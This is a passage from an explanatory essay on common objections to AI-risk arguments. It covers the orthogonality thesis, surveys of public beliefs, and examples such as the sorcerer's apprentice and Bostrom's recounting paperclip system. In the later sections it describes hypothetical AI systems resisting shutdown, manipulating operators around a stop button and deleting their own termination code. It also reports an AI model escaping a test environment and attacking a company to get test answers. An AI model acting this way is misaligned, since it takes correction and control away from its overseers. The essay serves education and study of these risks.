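Even if all three claims were true, people would be safe only if it really were morally better to keep them alive. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom imagines that the correct morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine that discovered this and acted on it would have reason to convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine converts almost the entire accessible universe but sets aside the Milky Way for us.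 The essay, however, holds that if it really were objectively good for the machine to kill us, we shouldn't try to prevent it. Newcomers who are comforted by the idea of a perfectly moral machine probably assume that it would keep people alive.

### A clever mind would see that its goal is silly

Many people who have no view on moral realism still find it absurd that a genius would spend eternity collecting stamps. They expect it to ask itself at some point why it is doing so. Müller and Cannon develop this intuition into an argument. A superintelligent machine is supposed to think of everything relevant to its goal, including bribing its opponents and preventing anyone from switching it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also consider whether the goal is any good, and write that drawing the line there "seems to be arbitrary".

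Häggström agrees that the machine could ask the question, and he expects it to reflect on its final goal at least sometimes, though he leaves open how often. But he disputes the result, because the machine would judge its goal by that same goal, as the stamp planner did when it rejected the plan to rewrite its scoring rule. People who call the goal "silly" are judging it from outside, by their own sense of what is worth doing.

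David Hume called reason the slave of the passions and held that no passion could be derived from reason alone. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) apply this view to AI in *AGI Safety Literature Review* and conclude that a system would use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless". In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung gives the example of someone whose goal is for their football team to win. They have a reason not to let that goal change, because if it did, they might end up playing for the other side. Even if they knew that other goals were nobler, that knowledge alone would not give them a reason to switch.

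The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, see that preserving ecosystems was worthier, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until a worthier project turned up. This answer makes the thesis somewhat too easy to defend, since any machine that gives up its goal can be said to have had a different one all along. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

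A machine may still change its goal in response to a threat or a bribe, like the paperclip machine facing a more powerful rival. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) treat such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in any environment. The cases do not refute a weaker version, which says that each combination is possible in at least one environment. Such changes have nothing to do with whether the goal is good, so they give little reason to expect an intelligent machine to become good.

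People, though, do seem to abandon careers, religions and feuds after thinking them over. Häggström suggests that this is because humans don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try out one after another until something fits. The closest human equivalent he gives for the paperclip machine is an addict who robs his own mother to pay for heroin. But trained models could turn out to be more like ordinary confused people than like the addict. No one has shown that a current chatbot has a single final goal to protect. GPT-4o's apparent values changed easily in the experiments on insecure code, though the change came from further training and not from the model's own reasoning. If a future system's goals are equally unsettled, reflection might change them, but nobody can say in advance that it would change them for the better.

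Explainers also use the example of contraception. Natural selection shaped human beings by favouring whatever led to more surviving descendants. People have understood this since the nineteenth century, yet they still use contraception without feeling that they are failing at their purpose. So a mind can know what shaped it and what that process favoured, and still care about other things. The example is therefore a good answer to the hope that an AI would adopt its designers' aims once it understood them.

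The contraception example is less useful against the idea that a clever mind would drop a silly goal, and critics of the orthogonality thesis use it too. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that evolution built humans to breed but also gave them general reasoning, which they have used to work out moral truths and overcome some of their instincts. An AI might do the same with whatever its training instils. But people who use contraception have not, on the whole, reasoned their way out of a desire for as many descendants as possible, because few of them ever had one. They wanted sex, love and perhaps a few children, and they still do. Contraception shows that the process that shapes a mind can leave it with goals that differ from what the process selected for, but not whether a mind can reason its way out of the goals it has.

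### Only a being with feelings can want anything

Other newcomers would say that this is irrelevant, because a machine has no feelings and so can't want stamps or anything else. On this view, wanting something means longing for it, enjoying it or being disappointed not to get it. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer running a program has no beliefs or desires of its own, however convincingly it behaves. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks making a related point. He thought that people worried about AI were confusing recent progress in one part of the field with the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence".

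The reply is that the danger doesn't depend on whether the machine wants anything in this sense. A heat-seeking missile has no feelings or desires, but it turns when the aircraft turns and can still hit it. The argument about AI depends on whether a system keeps choosing actions that lead to a certain result and adjusts when something gets in the way. We can say that such a system has a goal without claiming that it experiences anything. The missile is a limited example, since somebody else chose its target and it can do only one thing. It shows that a machine can pursue a target without feeling anything, but not that it could come to pursue something nobody chose.

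People tend to connect having intentions with having feelings. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI how far language models, the systems behind chatbots, had each of 40 mental capacities. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning an average of 4.60, and emotional ones 1.75. When the researchers grouped the capacities whose ratings went together, "having intentions" and "having free will" fell in the emotional group. Someone who agrees that a chatbot reasons may therefore resist the idea that it intends anything.

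Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried to separate autonomy from sentience in four experiments with 2,702 participants, who read about an invented assistant called Corion. In one experiment, Corion either could not turn itself on or did so whenever it liked and set its own goals. The independent Corion once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. Its description included no pleasures or pains, but participants rated its ability to feel and sense about 30 points higher than the other version's on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, participants read that Corion did or didn't have feelings, and those who read that it did rated its autonomy about 37 points higher.

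People can find an AI threatening without thinking that it feels. Across the experiments, describing Corion as autonomous increased the perceived threat from AI more than describing it as sentient did. This suggests that an explainer can raise the concern by talking about what a system does on its own, without first persuading anyone that it is sentient.

Word choice may still matter. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as companions with intentions of their own. Those viewers rated the models higher on emotional as well as cognitive capacities, even when the researchers excluded the capacities the video had mentioned. Saying that an AI "wants" to make paperclips may likewise bring feelings to mind, and a listener who is sure that machines have none will then dismiss the whole story. Saying that the system keeps picking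 whatever leads to more paperclips is duller, but it gives that listener less to object to.

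## The belief that a computer only does what it is told

People who accept that a very capable machine isn't necessarily good may still feel safe around one because they believe a computer only does what it is told. Harket's father seems to have reasoned this way.

### A reassurance and a warning

Some people say "a computer only does what it is told" as a reassurance that the machine will do nothing we did not order. Others, especially programmers, mean it as a warning that the machine will do what we wrote, even if we meant something else.

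Suppose a tenant tells her bank to pay her landlord £900 on the first of every month. She has no reason to fear that the bank's computer will start paying a different landlord. But if she moves out in June and forgets to cancel the order, the computer will keep paying her old landlord in July and August, as she told it to. The warning that an AI could have the wrong goals applies to cases like this, where the computer carries out an order she no longer wants.

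The word "told" can refer to the instruction itself or to what the person meant by it. A computer that follows its instructions exactly can still do things nobody intended, because instructions can have consequences that their author never thought of. The belief is reassuring only if there are no such consequences. The author of a ten-line program can check for them by reading it through, but nobody can do that for a program of several million lines that hundreds of people wrote over twenty years.

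Both readings also assume that somebody wrote the instructions that determine what the machine does, but a trained model doesn't get its behaviour that way.

### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The belief is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished building. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas about its powers, because she expected people to overrate it at first and then, in disappointment, undervalue it. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

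Mark Halpern argues in an essay for The American Scholar that Ada Lovelace's words still correctly describe what computers are. On his reading she made two claims: computers are limited to tasks that people know how to spell out for them, and no task of that kind is beyond them. He thinks the second claim explains why computers keep achieving things that look like thought. People keep discovering how to break tasks down into simple steps, and the machine runs through those steps very fast. He argues that someone who slowed it down enough to follow each step would see no thinking.

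Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he treated her remark as one of several objections to the idea that machines could think. He pointed out that she had no evidence that the machine she knew about could originate anything, but that this did not show that no machine ever would. He then considered the related claim that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that a person who knows a fact also sees everything that follows from it.

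Halpern dislikes this reply. He calls it "shabby" of Turing to suggest that Lovelace might have left room for originality because she didn't write the word "only", when elsewhere in the same paper Turing paraphrased her as if she had written it. He also argues that a surprising result doesn't prove that a machine thinks, because surprise depends on what the audience expected. If a magician promises to make an elephant vanish, the audience is surprised when it does, but would also be surprised if the curtain opened and the elephant was still there.

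That seems right, but the argument about safety doesn't require a machine to think or have a will of its own. It depends only on Turing's smaller point, that a person can order something without foreseeing it. Halpern accepts this. He writes that if a designer puts enough layers of processing between what a system detects and what it does, it may become impossible to foresee how the system will handle a particular situation. The result may horrify the programmer who inadvertently caused it. In missile defence, the operators would have no time to correct an oversight in the design, and everyone would have to live or die with it. Halpern considers fears of robots taking over baseless and denies that a machine could have a will of its own, yet he writes that robots will do "exactly what we have told them to do" and adds that this is "not necessarily what we want them to do".

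Turing had gone further in the last part of his paper, where he proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine. He therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a draughts (checkers) program that learned by practising and could beat him after some hours. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May, discusses game-playing programs of this kind and rejects the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener was particularly worried that a machine could act much faster than people can think. Even if they could inspect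 and criticise it in principle, their criticism would come after the damage was done. So when we can't step in once a machine has started, we need to be sure beforehand that the purpose we have given it is the one we really want.

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* in September, under Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added. He insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

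Both men were right about what the draughts program did. It scored each position by adding up features, such as which side had more pieces, and gave some features more weight than others. It adjusted these weights as it played. Samuel wrote the procedure for adjusting them but didn't choose the resulting weights. A program that made only the moves he would have told it to make could not have beaten him. He still considered all of this something he had put into the program.

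Samuel's claim is hard to deny in that broad sense, but it offers little comfort, because it would be just as true if the machine caused a catastrophe. The danger would come from the subsidiary intentions. In Samuel's sense, a programmer who orders a machine to achieve some result has also ordered whatever intermediate steps the machine works out, including steps the programmer would have forbidden if they had come to mind. Samuel had a good answer to anyone who feared a machine with a rebellious will, but it doesn't address Wiener's concern, which was whether people would give machines the right purposes.

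The reassurance includes a view about blame that is worth keeping. Halpern worries that people will blame robots for what their programmers and commanders have done. Someone who thinks of an AI system as an independent villain may forget to ask who built it and who decided to use it. But knowing whom to blame afterwards does not prevent the harm.

### How many people believe it

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey from the same year in which 1,101 American adults said whether they agreed and why. It sorts the explanations given by the 342 who disagreed.

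Only 8.8 per cent of these people, about 30, said that AI would be under our control. One of them wrote that AI "will only do as programed". The most common objection, at 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more, while 23.4 per cent said AI would not cause extinction and 21.6 per cent said it was not a threat yet (an answer could count under more than one heading). About 17 people, or 5.0 per cent, said that AI was not capable of causing harm. One of them repeated the argument about feelings, seeing no reason for AI to take over "because they don't experience actual emotion".

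Even the 8.8 per cent includes several different beliefs. Some people thought a machine could never go beyond its program. Others expected regulation to keep AI in check, thought it should be easy to program it to act responsibly, or didn't see why somebody couldn't just shut it off. One respondent argued that companies clearly control exactly what their AI does, since most have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Only the first of these is the belief that a computer does just what it is told. The researchers warn that people may not know their real reasons and may supply plausible ones afterwards. They also did not weight the sample to match the American population.

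Far more people accept the belief when asked about it directly. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. It asked whether generative AI systems, which produce text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 41.5 per cent agreed, 33.3 per cent disagreed, and the rest did neither. The two surveys asked such different questions that they can't show whether the belief has become more common since 2023. But they suggest that an explainer who waits for a listener to raise this objection will often miss it, because the listener may take the belief for granted.

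Agreeing with the statement does not reveal which reading a person has in mind. In the same survey, 69.5 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful consequences. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 11 per cent agreed with both statements. Those views are consistent, and a programmer would say roughly the same.

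Other answers are harder to reconcile. Among respondents, 65.3 per cent agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, though it would be odd to hold a device responsible if it only follows orders. By the same arithmetic, at least one respondent in fifteen must have agreed with both statements. Many people probably have no settled view of what these systems are and answer each question as it comes.

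Some respondents seemed to apply the belief that a computer only does what it is told to chatbots' mistakes, and to blame the user for them. About 18 per cent agreed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and 15 per cent that it makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way.

### Concern about AI is not the same as doubt about control

By 2026 Americans had become fairly gloomy about AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 per cent thought it did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier but close to the 40 per cent of 2023. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 42 per cent expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years and 17 per cent positively. ABC News reported that 63 per cent of people in a Pew Research Center survey thought AI was advancing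 too quickly.

Much of these people's concern is compatible with the belief that computers only do as they are told, so some of them may still hold it. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, and an employer can replace staff with a perfectly obedient machine. Someone may also worry about their personal information without imagining that the software has plans for it.

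Other polls have covered control more directly. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 66 per cent said that AI systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the survey. Before answering, respondents read a description of such systems that mentioned critics' warnings of extreme risks. The question didn't measure how likely they thought loss of control was, so a person could call it an excellent reason and still think it would never happen.

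Agreement was 77 per cent among respondents who scored best on 16 questions about what AI can already do, and 52 per cent among those who scored worst. The reassurance may fade as people learn more, but the test makes that hard to judge. Its questions included whether AI can already deceive people and whether it can already act to prevent someone shutting it down. Fewer than half of respondents gave the answer counted as correct on either. Anyone who firmly believed that computers only follow orders would have lost marks on both, so some of the link between knowledge and concern was built into the scoring.

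People are also reluctant to give AI the last word. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, in which fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Half described themselves as worried about the technology. But someone might want a human parole officer because they suspect the machine has aims of its own, or because they expect it to apply a rule rigidly to a case the rule's authors never imagined. The second is an old complaint about bureaucracy, and a person who makes it already understands that a machine can go wrong by doing what it is told.

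### What people think happens inside a chatbot

Many people think of chatbots as ordinary programs, which would make it natural to believe that a chatbot only does what it is told. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the answers to questions about what goes on inside a chatbot.

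Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39 per cent chose the most accurate answer, that the systems had read huge amounts of text. A third thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23 per cent that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Another question was what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---:|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
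| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

If a chatbot works from a database or a script, its words existed before anyone asked the question, so it can say something false or vicious only if a person has already stored it there. About two thirds of respondents chose one of these two pictures. Their belief resembles Samuel's view that nothing comes out that has not gone in, which is much less true of chatbots than of the kind of system he was describing.

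The question forced people to pick one answer, and some of those who chose the database may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web, as many now do. Still, using the tools didn't seem to help. Only 27 per cent of regular users chose the answer about guessing words. The Rutgers survey found something similar a year later. Of all adults, 59 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when asked whether 12 statements about it were accurate, they averaged 48 per cent correct, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Among daily users, 82 per cent claimed to understand the basics, and they averaged 49 per cent.

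Children disagree about it too. For *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues set up a booth at a university open day and gave 106 children, mostly aged about 9 to 14, puzzles made of coloured grids. The children had to work out from a few examples the rule that turned one grid into another, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers then asked each child to write down whether an AI could solve the puzzles, and how.

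The answers fell into three groups. Thirty-eight children described AI as finding patterns in data and learning from examples. Thirty-four treated reasoning as something AI has because robots are very smart. The remaining 34 thought that AI applies rules or information it was given, often by the people who programmed it. A girl in fourth grade, aged about nine or ten, wrote, "If the people who program it can, AI can do it too". But a program can also do better than its programmer, as Samuel's did when it beat him.

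Not all of those 34 children believed that AI only follows exact instructions, since some thought it would find the answer on the internet. The word "programmed" didn't reliably indicate that belief either. A girl in seventh grade wrote that AI "is programmed to recognize patterns in data", and the researchers counted her among those who understood that it learns. When a newcomer says that AI is programmed, an explainer may need to ask what they mean before correcting them.

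Among the children, the idea that AI is naturally clever disappeared after sixth grade, and by seventh grade the most common explanation was that AI learns from data. The kinds of AI a child had used made no statistically significant difference to the answers. The researchers suggest that children who believed AI runs on fixed rules probably got the idea from ordinary programming, where the rules are fixed. They did not record which children had programmed before, so this remains a guess. If it is right, some programming experience may make people more confident that a computer does exactly what it is told, which would be awkward for explainers.

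### What programming experience changes

Beginning programmers don't behave as if computers do exactly what they are told. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, argued that many of their mistakes come from a single "superbug". They act as though there were a "hidden mind somewhere in the programming language" that can interpret what they write intelligently. Pea found such mistakes among students from primary school to college age, and argued that they did not depend on which language the students were learning.

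Pea divided the mistakes into three classes, which he called parallelism, intentionality and egocentrism. An invented greenhouse program illustrates them. Its first line switches on the fan if the temperature is above 25 degrees, and the lines after it measure the temperature every minute and display it.

The computer checks the first line once, at the start, and moves on, but a beginner may expect it to keep checking and start the fan whenever the greenhouse gets hot, as a gardener with the same note would. This is the mistake about parallelism, expecting several lines to be active at the same time. A beginner who makes the mistake about intentionality expects the program to act with a purpose, running the fan because the plants need it. With egocentrism, the beginner leaves out a step, such as switching the fan off again, because it seems too obvious to mention. In all three cases, the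 beginner expects the computer to do what they meant, even where the written instructions differ.

Someone can sincerely offer the reassurance that computers only do what they are told while also expecting them to grasp what people mean, if they count the meaning as part of "what they are told." The warning has no force for that person because they see no gap between the instruction and the intention. They notice the gap when they have to find out why the plants died and discover that the program followed its instructions exactly. Programmers have this experience constantly, and some of their mistakes, such as accidentally writing a loop that never ends, have become stock examples for explaining AI risk.

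Modern software gives people fewer chances to learn this. When Pea was writing, a misplaced comma could stop a program from running. A chatbot today will usually work out what someone meant from a misspelled, half-finished request, so it is often sensible to expect it to interpret requests intelligently. People who have only used computers this way may find it harder to imagine one that follows an instruction in a way nobody intended.

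But programming experience mainly teaches the warning and can leave the reassurance intact. A programmer can usually trace a fault in a conventional program to a particular line and rewrite it. After years of this, it is natural to think of any computer's misbehaviour as a human error that someone can find and fix. Samuel knew as much about programming a learning machine as anyone alive, and he still thought Wiener's fears had no foundation. One of Harket's readers had failed to convince friends from an IT faculty, who may have been in a similar position.

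A well-known classroom exercise shows children what programming is like without using a computer. The children write instructions for making a sandwich, usually with peanut butter and jam, and the teacher follows them to the letter. If the instructions say to put the peanut butter on the bread, the teacher places the unopened jar on top of the loaf. If they say to spread the jam but don't mention a knife, the teacher uses a hand. The children rewrite their instructions and try again, and after a few rounds someone's instructions produce a sandwich.

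The exercise directly addresses the superbug. The children leave out the lid and the knife because any person would know about them, then discover that they were relying on the reader's good sense. Afterwards they are less likely to confuse what they wrote with what they meant. An adult who has never programmed can learn the same thing in about ten minutes, so the exercise is a good introduction to the warning.

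The exercise doesn't weaken the reassurance this belief offers, and probably strengthens it. The teacher does only what is in the instructions and stops when they run out. The worst result is a sticky table, everyone can see each mistake as it happens, and the children can always correct the line that caused it. The children could reasonably conclude that computers are stupid but harmless, and that anyone who writes carefully enough will get what they want.

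That conclusion doesn't apply to a system that receives a goal and finds the steps itself. The stamp collector's owner never wrote a line of code about taking over other people's computers, so there was no faulty line to correct. The exercise would be closer to that case if the children gave the teacher a goal, such as making sure nobody in the room is hungry, and let the teacher choose the method. The teacher might then meet the goal by sending the hungry children out of the room.

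The teacher in the exercise knows how to open a jar, and puts it on the loaf unopened because the rules of the game are to act on the words. In this respect the teacher is like the system in the cancer example. But the exercise also seems to suggest that the machine fails because it doesn't understand, and that a cleverer machine would therefore do better. An explainer can correct this impression by asking the class, once the sandwich is finished, whether they think their teacher really didn't know how to make one.

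## Loops that never end

A loop is a group of instructions that a computer repeats. A program that prints 500 payslips needs only one set of printing instructions and an order to repeat them for each employee. Explainers like loops because a loop can go wrong in a way that even people who have never programmed can see.

Many shampoo bottles carry one in the instruction "lather, rinse, repeat". In pseudocode, which is ordinary language laid out like a program, it might look like this:

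```
1  Wet the hair
2  Lather
3  Rinse
4  Go back to line 2
```

A person who reads this on a bottle washes once or twice and gets out of the shower. A computer that followed it would reach line 4, return to line 2 and repeat this forever, because the program lacks a stopping condition, which is a test that ends the loop. Changing line 4 to "Go back to line 2 unless you have already rinsed twice" would add one.

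A stopping condition can also fail. Suppose a programmer tells a hair-washing robot to keep washing until its sensor reads 100 per cent clean. If the local water leaves a film on the hair and the reading never gets above 99, the robot will keep washing until somebody unplugs it.

People know what washing is for, so they can tell when they have done enough. A machine can't tell unless someone specifies what counts as enough, and the shampoo example teaches this in about a minute. In the sandwich exercise, the teacher stopped when the instructions ran out, so the shampoo example adds a case where they never do.

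But the example can equally support the reassuring view that "a computer only does what it is told". In a forum argument about whether machines can go beyond their programming, one programmer recalled tracing many bizarre problems to "a bad loop", a wrong index value or a missing symbol, and concluded that strange behaviour comes from bugs, not from computers deciding to go off on their own. Another participant replied that if a bug in their own program wiped their hard drive, finding the faulty line afterwards wouldn't bring back their files. The programmer didn't dispute this, and had written blog posts about how bugs could turn an army of machines against people. Earlier in the argument, though, the programmer had suggested that anyone who doesn't want a machine to do something can just tell it not to.

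Switching the program off is good advice for a loop. The shampoo program has no goal. Line 4 sends the computer back to line 2 whether the hair is dirty or clean, and the program doesn't look for another bottle when the first is empty. It also does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off, since none of its lines involve the switch. On a modern computer, a program stuck in a loop usually wastes processor time until the user closes it. Some endless loops are deliberate, like the one that keeps a lift's control system waiting for the next passenger to press a button.

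The argument for AI risk is about systems that pursue a result, find new ways to reach it and may have a reason to stay switched on. A newcomer who has heard only the shampoo example will ask why nobody would switch the system off, and nothing in the example answers that question.

### The sorcerer's apprentice

The best-known story of this kind is Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". An apprentice tired of fetching water enchants a broom to do it for him, then finds he doesn't know how to stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves get up and carry water, so the room floods twice as fast until his master comes home and breaks the spell. Many people know the story from Disney's 1940 film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice.

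Wiener used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the article that Samuel set out to refute, to illustrate his worry that people would react to a machine too late. The apprentice can see the water rising, but the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might not learn that he should have stopped production six months earlier until unsaleable bottles had bankrupted him. Wiener compared this to a patient whose muscles work perfectly but who can't stand up because he can't sense the position of his body.

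*The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) applies the poem to recent cases of AI systems breaking out of test environments. By its account, an OpenAI model attacked the company Hugging Face in search of the answers to a test, and its agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them. The delay fits Wiener's use of the story well, but the attack fits the poem less well because the broom only carries water, while the OpenAI model found a route nobody had given it.

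The story doesn't show whether the broom is running a loop or has a goal. Letting the well run dry would be one way to tell. A broom running a loop would keep lowering its pail into the empty well, but a broom whose goal was a full cauldron would go to the river.

Soares treats the broom as having a goal. He told Nautilus, a science magazine, that *Fantasia* illustrates the danger much better than the Terminator films because the broom does its task too well rather than rebelling. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a MIRI article based on his talk at Google, he imagines that Mickey has programmed the broom with a scoring rule, like the stamp planner's. A full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. Extra water adds nothing to the score, so one might expect the broom to stop once the cauldron is full.

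The broom doesn't stop because it picks the action with the highest expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Even when the broom is 99.9 per cent sure, it can raise the probability a little by fetching another pail if it has time. Mickey would count a flooded workshop as a serious loss, but he left flooding out of the scoring rule.

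The same rule gives the broom a reason to avoid being switched off, if it can work out that it can't top up a leaking cauldron once it's off. Soares considers an obvious fix: add a stop button and score the broom 1 for shutting down whenever someone has pressed it. But if shutting down is easier than filling the cauldron, the broom will try to get Mickey to press the button. Mickey could adjust the scores so that the broom expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. But then it has no reason to keep the button working, and would accept an update that removed it.

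When Soares gave the talk, he knew of no method that avoided all these problems. He claimed that designers would have to do extra work to make it possible to shut down a capable system, not that shutting one down is impossible.

### Exactly ten paperclips

In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom describes a system that has to make 32 paperclips and then keeps testing whether it has succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of his later book, gives a version with ten. A newcomer can follow the argument using invented numbers, without imagining a magic broom.

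Suppose the system must make exactly ten paperclips, so it can't make spares to be safe. Success is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. The system is 99 per cent sure that it has made ten. It can stop or count them again. Counting again makes success more likely because it may reveal a mistake that the system can then correct.

| Recount | Chance of success afterwards | Gain | Gain minus a cost of 0.001 |
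|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None yet | 0.99 | | |
| First | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Second | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
| Third | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

If recounting uses up nothing the system values, the system never has a reason to stop. Each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, so there is always some left for another recount to reduce. The system may even have a reason to acquire better scales, more cameras and more computers to help it check.

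The system keeps recounting because each time it compares its options, another recount scores highest. Its behavior resembles the shampoo loop, but its program contains no instruction to repeat. If it found a better way of checking, it would use that instead, and it would treat someone coming to unplug it as a threat to the next check.

Now suppose that each recount costs 0.001, perhaps for the electricity. The first is worth doing, because it gains 0.009. The second would gain only 0.0009, less than its cost, so the system stops after the first. The exact cost hardly matters, because even if each recount cost a thousandth as much, the system would do only three more.

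So the system keeps checking because checking costs it nothing, not because it is intelligent or because of anything peculiar about paperclips. In Bostrom's footnote, it keeps going only if there is "no relevant cost" to doing so. He adds that cost might not stop a superintelligent system, because resources would keep getting easier to obtain as its technology improved. A cost ends the checking only if it doesn't shrink as fast as the gains do. If every recount in the table cost a tenth as much as the one before, starting at 0.001, each would gain nine times what it cost and the system would never stop.

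### Would anyone build it without a limit?

Critics of the example think there would normally be costs. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he won't pursue it because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. He also rejects the idea that costs must be low for a superintelligence. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so saying that a superintelligence's costs would be low assumes something about its desires. He argues that people who accept the orthogonality thesis should be wary of such assumptions.

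Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building factories or hoarding resources would be irrational for it, because this would delay the delivery. This seems right for the trip to the shop. After delivery, though, a system that loses nothing by checking could still try to confirm that it had brought milk and that the carton held a quart. A deadline would deal with this better. If the goal is to deliver the milk by six o'clock, checking after six can't change whether the system succeeded, and Bostrom notes that in the standard models, information that can't affect any decision has no value. *Superintelligence 12* also suggests using short time horizons to make large infrastructure investments less attractive.

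Several commenters in that discussion argue that any sensible designer would include limits. One cites the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", meaning they take a good enough option and move on to the next problem. Another says nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. A third would restrict the machine's computing time, energy and the area it can touch, and let it accept about 89 to 95 per cent certainty.

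These are good reasons to doubt that a company would accidentally build an AI that recounts its ten paperclips forever. Somebody pays for the computers and would notice a machine that spent all night counting. But a limit restricts only what it measures. An electricity budget would have made Mickey's broom stop sooner, but its goal still wouldn't have included keeping the floor dry. A stopping condition also doesn't prevent harm on the way to the goal, since a system could do something terrible to get its ten paperclips and then switch itself off on schedule.

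One commenter would therefore tell the machine to make ten paperclips and do nothing else, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. If the machine can't understand these restrictions, the commenter argues, there is no reason to think it can understand "ten paperclips" either. But the restrictions are much harder to specify. Engineers can test whether a system recognises a paperclip, but they would also have to say which of an action's countless small effects count as disturbing the world, when even buying the wire disturbs it a little.

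It also matters where in the system the limit goes. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum discussion of Bostrom's 32 paperclips, considers a separate line of code that shuts the system down once it is sufficiently sure of success. The post first raises the worry that the system would have to check whether it was that sure, then check the check, and so on. It then answers that the system doesn't need to know how sure it is, because the line takes effect as soon as its confidence reaches the required level.

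A commenter accepts that this would work for a system that can't rewrite itself and doesn't know the line is there. A system that could improve its own code might delete the line, because stopping early slightly lowers its score. A penalty inside the scoring rule should be more durable, because the system would use that same rule to judge any proposal to remove it, as the stamp planner did. Another commenter adds that the penalty must also apply to any helpers the system uses, or it could save its own electricity by having them do the recounting.

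The writers most worried about AI don't base their argument on a single limited goal. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies expects a superintelligence to care about hundreds or even millions of strange things, and says that more resources would always help with any preferences that can never be fully satisfied. A sensible limit on the paperclips would make little difference if the system also wanted something without limit. This reply is harder to answer by adding a penalty for each recount, but it assumes that training would give a system open-ended preferences, which the example of the ten paperclips can't show.

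## Wishes, genies and paperclips

In a wish story, the wish comes true and the wisher regrets it, but the owner of the system in the last example did want ten paperclips and could complain only that the system never stopped checking them.

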